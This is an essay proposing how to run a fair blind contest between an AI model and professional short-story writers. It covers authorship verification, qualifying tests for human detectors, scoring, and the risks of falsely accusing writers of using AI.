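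*Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) describes a scale of creativity that runs from "Big-C" (eminent masters) through "Pro-C" (working professionals) and "little-c" (amateurs and everyday problem-solving) to "mini-c" (children). The company's claim is about published authors, so the contest needs Pro-C writers, such as people who have sold at least three stories to magazines. The organisers should advertise openly and draw 125 names by lot from everyone who qualifies, so that they can't pick weak opponents or unusually strong ones. They should also pay what a good magazine would, since a badly paid writer has little reason to try hard.

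### Writing under the same conditions

The writer and the model should receive each brief in the same words, for example "A piano tuner visits a house where she used to live". Otherwise judges may respond to the subject rather than the writing. Both should also have the same length limit, because Li and colleagues found that longer stories got slightly higher creativity ratings and had to correct for this afterwards.

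Equal time is harder to define. If each side has two days, a person may finish one story while the model writes hundreds of drafts. That seems acceptable as long as the model chooses which draft to submit, because rejecting bad drafts is part of writing. The company's staff must not choose for it, edit the result or ask for another attempt, just as the human writers get no outside editor.

The organisers then use every story. If they would rather test each side's best work, they can ask both sides for three stories per brief and have one editor, who doesn't know who wrote them, pick the best from each set. Selecting from only one side would make the comparison unfair.

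All the stories must be new and unpublished, so that judges cannot remember them and the model cannot have trained on the human ones. The organisers should still search for the model's sentences in existing books and websites, because the model could have copied text the judges have never read.

Before the judges read the stories, an assistant removes names and file properties, puts everything in one typeface and makes the quotation marks match. A copy-editor who doesn't know who wrote which story corrects spelling mistakes in both the human and machine stories, because a typing error could reveal a human writer but is irrelevant to judging the story. The copy-editor leaves awkward sentences and odd punctuation alone, since those are part of the writing.

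### Checking that people wrote the human stories

If some of the "human" stories are partly machine-made, nobody can tell how well the judges did. Organisers can't assume that writers work alone. The 2026 Hoshi award, a Japanese prize that allows AI, counted 491 of its 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, according to *Award-Winning AI Literature*. The winner of its top prize apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. The contest therefore needs an exact rule, for example that writers may use a spellchecker but not a chatbot for plots, names, research or wording.

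To guard against AI use, Li and colleagues blocked pasting on their website, recorded typing, and asked participants whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect payment. They also became suspicious when several participants, working separately, submitted stories about a dragon and a world without pain. They dropped 40 of 467 stories, including later versions that built on suspect ones. But blocking pasting does not stop someone from retyping a chatbot's story from a phone.

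A contest with 125 writers can run stricter checks. The writers could come in groups to a supervised room, see the brief for the first time there, and work on the organisers' computers without phones or internet access. The computers would record every keystroke, so the organisers could see each story's false starts and deletions. Some people write badly in an unfamiliar room, which would favour the machine, so a practice day beforehand is worth the expense. The organisers should also keep all the machine's prompts and outputs to show that nobody improved its stories.

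Records made during the writing also protect honest writers. In October 2026, *The Atlantic* published an article suggesting that Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, had used AI. He denied it. The Caine Prize's *Press* describes a month-long review that included interviews and an independent forensic analysis of his files. He had four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of work. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and he kept the prize. An equally innocent writer who saved every change over the same file could have much less evidence.

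### Three groups of judges

The guessing panel should have three groups of 18 people, because each group answers a different question.

| Group | What their answers show |
|---|---|
| Short-story writers and editors | Whether people who know the craft notice a difference |
| People who have proved they can recognise machine prose | Whether there is a difference that anyone can notice |
| Ordinary readers | Whether the usual audience would notice |

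Each judge reads one of the two stories from every brief, chosen at random, so that every story gets nine answers from each group. Nobody reads both, because a judge who did could compare them, which would turn the contest into a paired test. With ten control stories added, each judge reads about 200,000 words. That is a lot, but each of the five expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study read about as much.

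The organisers should report the groups separately. Lamb and colleagues warn against combining experts with non-experts, because novices' ratings of creative work are often unrelated to experts' ratings and sometimes run in the opposite direction. The same caution makes sense for guesses about authorship. If the tested detectors are right 90% of the time and ordinary readers 45%, a combined average would not show how well either group did.

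Contest writers should not be judges, because they would recognise their own stories. If experts are scarce, a reasonable compromise is to let writers judge only each other's work, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did.

### Testing the detectors twice

Plenty of people believe they can recognise machine writing, so the detectors must earn their places. Applicants judge 20 stories, half of them by the model in the contest, and need 15 right answers to pass. Someone who tosses a coin for each story will pass about 2% of the time:

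[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

Here C(20,15) is the number of ways to get exactly 15 of 20 answers right. If 200 applicants all guess, about four will pass. The organisers should therefore give everyone who passes a second test with 20 new stories and the same pass mark. Only about one guesser in 2,300 would pass both tests, while a reader whose true accuracy is 85% would pass both 87% of the time.

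Russell and colleagues' qualifying test also had two stages. The first required four right answers on five articles that most of their pilot readers had got wrong. A guesser would pass 19% of the time, so this stage was a weak filter by itself, but a guesser would almost never pass the second, which required 54 right answers out of 60.

A candidate can pass on total score despite often mistaking human stories for machine ones. Someone who recognises all 20 machine stories across the two tests, but also calls half of the 20 human stories machine-made, gets 30 out of 40 and could pass both times. The organisers should therefore also reject anyone who calls more than four of the 20 human stories machine-made.

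The tests should use stories by the same model as the contest, because skill at spotting one model's writing may not carry over to another's, as one of Russell and colleagues' experts found with o1-pro. If hardly anyone passes, the organisers should report this and run the contest without this group. Lowering the pass mark until 18 people got through would fill the group with lucky guessers.

### Collecting honest answers

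Judges must not use AI while judging. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models recognise AI-written text as well as specialised detectors do, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. From a single text, they can sometimes name a human author, though they have more trouble with less well-known ones. A judge who pasted a story into a chatbot would be submitting the chatbot's answer instead of their own, and might also learn the author's name. Having judges read printed copies under supervision would prevent this.

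When the judges have finished, the organisers can run the same stories through several programs and report those results separately. If the programs reliably distinguish human-written stories from machine-written ones and the judges don't, the stories differ in some way the judges missed.

Instead of just writing "human" or "machine", judges should state the probability that a machine wrote the story. The organisers can then pay them in a way that rewards both accuracy and honesty about doubt. If p is the stated probability, and x is 1 for a machine story and 0 for a human one, the bonus for each story could be:

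$2 × [1 − (p − x)²]

A judge who is 80% sure that a machine wrote a story, and says so, expects to earn $1.68. Claiming to be 100% sure would lower that to $1.60, because each mistake would cost the judge more. The organisers should also pay a fixed fee for the reading.

Judges' stated confidence cannot replace a qualifying test. In the first batch of articles in Russell and colleagues' study, readers who did little better than chance rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the experts' average of 4.39.

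Judges should also say whether they recognise a story or think they know its author, and the organisers should exclude their answers for any such story. Everyone should answer alone before any discussion. Judges can record a second answer afterwards, but the organisers should announce beforehand that the first one counts, since the two may differ. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) had 115 readers judge AI stories immediately and again after reflection. Both the ratings and how far readers agreed changed substantially the second time.

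### What a majority vote can and cannot do

If each of nine judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability:

P = Σ C(9,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if a story misleads most people, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

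A good average can hide this. Suppose half the stories are easy, and each judge is right about them 80% of the time, while the other half are misleading, and each judge is right about them 40% of the time. The judges average 60%. The majority will get 98% of the easy stories right and 27% of the misleading ones, or about 62% overall, rather than the 73% expected if each judge had a 60% chance of being right about every story. The organisers should therefore publish the votes for each story and each judge's accuracy alongside the majority verdicts.

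### Controls with a weaker model and a human impostor

The organisers can use a much weaker model to check whether the judges were paying attention, as Jones and Bergen did with the chatbot ELIZA. They mix in 20 of its stories, written to similar briefs, and each judge reads ten of them. The stories should be readable, because even a careless judge would notice gibberish, and ordinary readers in a small pilot should recognise them as machine-written about 80% of the time. If a group of judges can't tell these stories from the human ones, its failure to recognise the stronger model's stories proves little.

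A second control, modelled on Turing's original game, has a human impostor try to fool the judges and uses the impostor's success as the standard for the machine. In *Evaluation of musical creativity and musical metacreation systems*, Agres, Forth and Wiggins knew of no creativity study that had done this, and thought it far from clear how anyone would arrange one.

A story contest could compare the model with a human imitator. The organisers pick 20 of the writers and ask each for two older, unpublished stories as samples. Another professional writer and the model study the samples, and each writes a new story in that author's style. New judges read the samples, then the author's contest story and one of the two imitations, and say which story is the author's. If the professional's imitations fool the judges 35% of the time and the model's 33%, the model imitates about as well as a professional.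 The professional's rate is a more reasonable standard than 50%, which even a skilled human imitator may not reach. The test measures imitation, so its result can supplement the creativity ratings but not replace them.

### How experts rate creativity

For the company's other claim, the organisers can use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It relies on the idea that people who know a field well can recognise creativity in it without a formula. Lamb and colleagues describe its main rules:

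- The makers all work in the same medium and have similar experience of it.
- The judges are experts in that medium.
- Nobody gives them a definition of creativity or a list of criteria.
- They must use the whole rating scale.
- They rate the works alone, without consulting one another.

The organisers then check how closely the experts agree. If agreement is high, the average rating becomes the measure of a work's creativity. Otherwise, the assessment has failed, and the organisers should not report the averages as a measurement.

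According to Lamb and colleagues, agreement is good in practice as long as the judges are expert enough, and non-experts lack it. Agres and colleagues likewise report reasonable reliability, including when researchers repeat the procedure in another session. Much of it comes from averaging. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k judges is:

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

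If judges' scores correlate with each other at only 0.3, a panel of four has a reliability of 0.63 and a panel of ten has 0.81. But high agreement does not prove that the experts are right, because people who trained in the same programmes and read the same magazines may share a prejudice.

For the contest, ten fiction editors could each rate the same 80 stories, a pair for each of 40 briefs drawn by lot. The organisers would tell the editors that they will learn about the authors afterwards, but wouldn't mention AI until every rating was in. The editors would then say whether they had suspected a machine, so that the organisers could check whether suspicion lowered their ratings. One of Amabile's rules is hard to follow here. The organisers can match the conditions, but nobody knows what it would mean for a model trained on more fiction than any person has read to have "similar experience"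 to a novelist.

Recent studies of AI-assisted stories have followed the technique loosely. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) used blind expert ratings to compare stories that children made with and without generative AI, but the experts rated several dimensions. Li and colleagues used overall creativity as their main measure, as Amabile recommends, but their 227 raters were not experts, and only four rated each story. They also told the raters that AI might have written any story. Their finding that AI stories were more creative therefore reflects ordinary readers' impressions.

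The same study shows why the editors should also look at several stories at once. Li and colleagues measured how much the stories written to one prompt differed from each other, on a scale where 0 would mean identical content. Human stories scored 0.53 and AI stories 0.19. In two of the AI stories, a researcher treats a conscious machine as compensation for a lost daughter. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, so newer ones may vary more. To find out, the organisers could have the model answer one brief ten times, ask ten people to write one story each to the same brief, and show the editors each set as a whole. They should add ten stories by a single author for a fairer comparison.

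### Asking the author to try again

Amabile's technique ignores how a work came about, as Agres and colleagues note, so the contest should end with a round of conversation. Five of the writers return to the supervised room. An editor who doesn't know which author is the machine sends typed requests to them and to the model, and the organisers release all the replies at fixed times so that speed gives nothing away. The requests might include:

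- Cut the story to 500 words and keep the ending.
- Retell the last scene from the point of view of the person who leaves.
- Explain why the narrator never names the town.
- Break a rule that the story follows, and make the result work.

The last request gives the model a chance to do what Boden calls transforming a style, which an ordinary brief rarely requires. The question about the town is less useful on its own, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for anything, and people also invent reasons after the fact. The editor can test the answer with a further request. If the author says that the narrator is ashamed of the town, the editor can ask for a version in which she is proud of it, and see whether the town is named and what else changes. The keystroke records and the model's saved drafts may also show whether an earlier version named the town.

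Six authors are too few for statistics. The organisers should publish the full exchanges and let readers form their own view.

### Deciding and reporting the result

Before anyone writes a story, the organisers should publish the rules for excluding answers, the pass mark for the control stories and the results that would count as success. For the guessing panel, they could calculate a 90% confidence interval for each group's recognition rate. If the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%, the group can't tell the stories apart well enough to matter. If it lies entirely above 55%, the group can tell which stories are which. If it lies entirely below 45%, the judges see a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Any other result is undecided. For creativity, the company might have to show that the model's average is no more than 0.3 points below the writers' on a seven-point scale.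 The company should also agree in writing that the organisers will publish the outcome, whatever it is.

The results should include every story, with its votes from each group, its confidence scores and any creativity ratings. Readers can then see whether a few strange stories account for the overall result. The organisers should name the exact version of the model, the date, the prompts and any tools it could use, because the verdict may not apply to the next version.

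Organizers should repeat the contest when an important new model appears, with new stories and newly tested detectors but the same rules. Lerch and colleagues say that differences in method make studies of machine music "essentially impossible" to compare, and fiction has the same problem. Keeping 25 of the human stories secret and reusing them in the next contest would also help. If judges call more of them machine-made the second time, the judges have become more suspicious, regardless of the new model's ability.

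### When judges accuse a person

Mistaking a human's story for a machine's can do more harm than the reverse. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that Kundizeza feared being accused of using AI would end his career, and that he thinks his work will always be under a shadow even though the prize's organisers cleared him. Jamir Nazir, who won the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, faced similar claims. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the foundation behind the prize was satisfied that he had not used AI.

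*The Atlantic* told NPR that Pangram had rated Kundizeza's story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. Those 25 results are limited evidence of Pangram's accuracy, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still clear 25 in a row about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). Larger studies of Pangram provide better evidence, but even a very accurate detector will sometimes flag an honest writer if people run it on enough stories. The Caine Prize concluded that detection tools alone cannot reliably show who wrote something, and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, gives similar advice.

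The organisers can reduce false accusations by requiring more votes, but they will then miss more machine stories. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time about both kinds of story, the results are:

| Votes needed to call a story machine-made | Human stories wrongly labelled | Machine stories caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 90% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 46% |

With 125 human stories, a simple majority would wrongly label about 12 as machine-written, while the stricter rule would mislabel one or none in most contests. Which rule is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false accusation does L times as much harm as a missed machine story, it makes sense to accuse someone only when the probability that a machine wrote the story is above L / (L + 1). If L is 20, that is about 95%.

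In a contest designed to test judges, a simple majority is enough to label a story, because the organisers already know who wrote what and a wrong label need not hurt anyone. They should publish the stories under code numbers and let the writers decide afterwards whether to be named. In a literary prize, a label can lose someone money and damage their reputation, so a jury that suspects a machine wrote an entry should ask for drafts and never decide on suspicion alone.

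The organisers should also check who gets accused. NPR notes that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, chair of the Caine Prize, called this racism. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors misclassified essays by non-native English speakers, although most studies of Pangram, a later program, have not found this. Human judges may make the same mistake if they know mainly American and British fiction. The organisers can measure this by recruiting writers from several English-speaking countries and comparing how often each group of judges mistakes their stories for the machine's.
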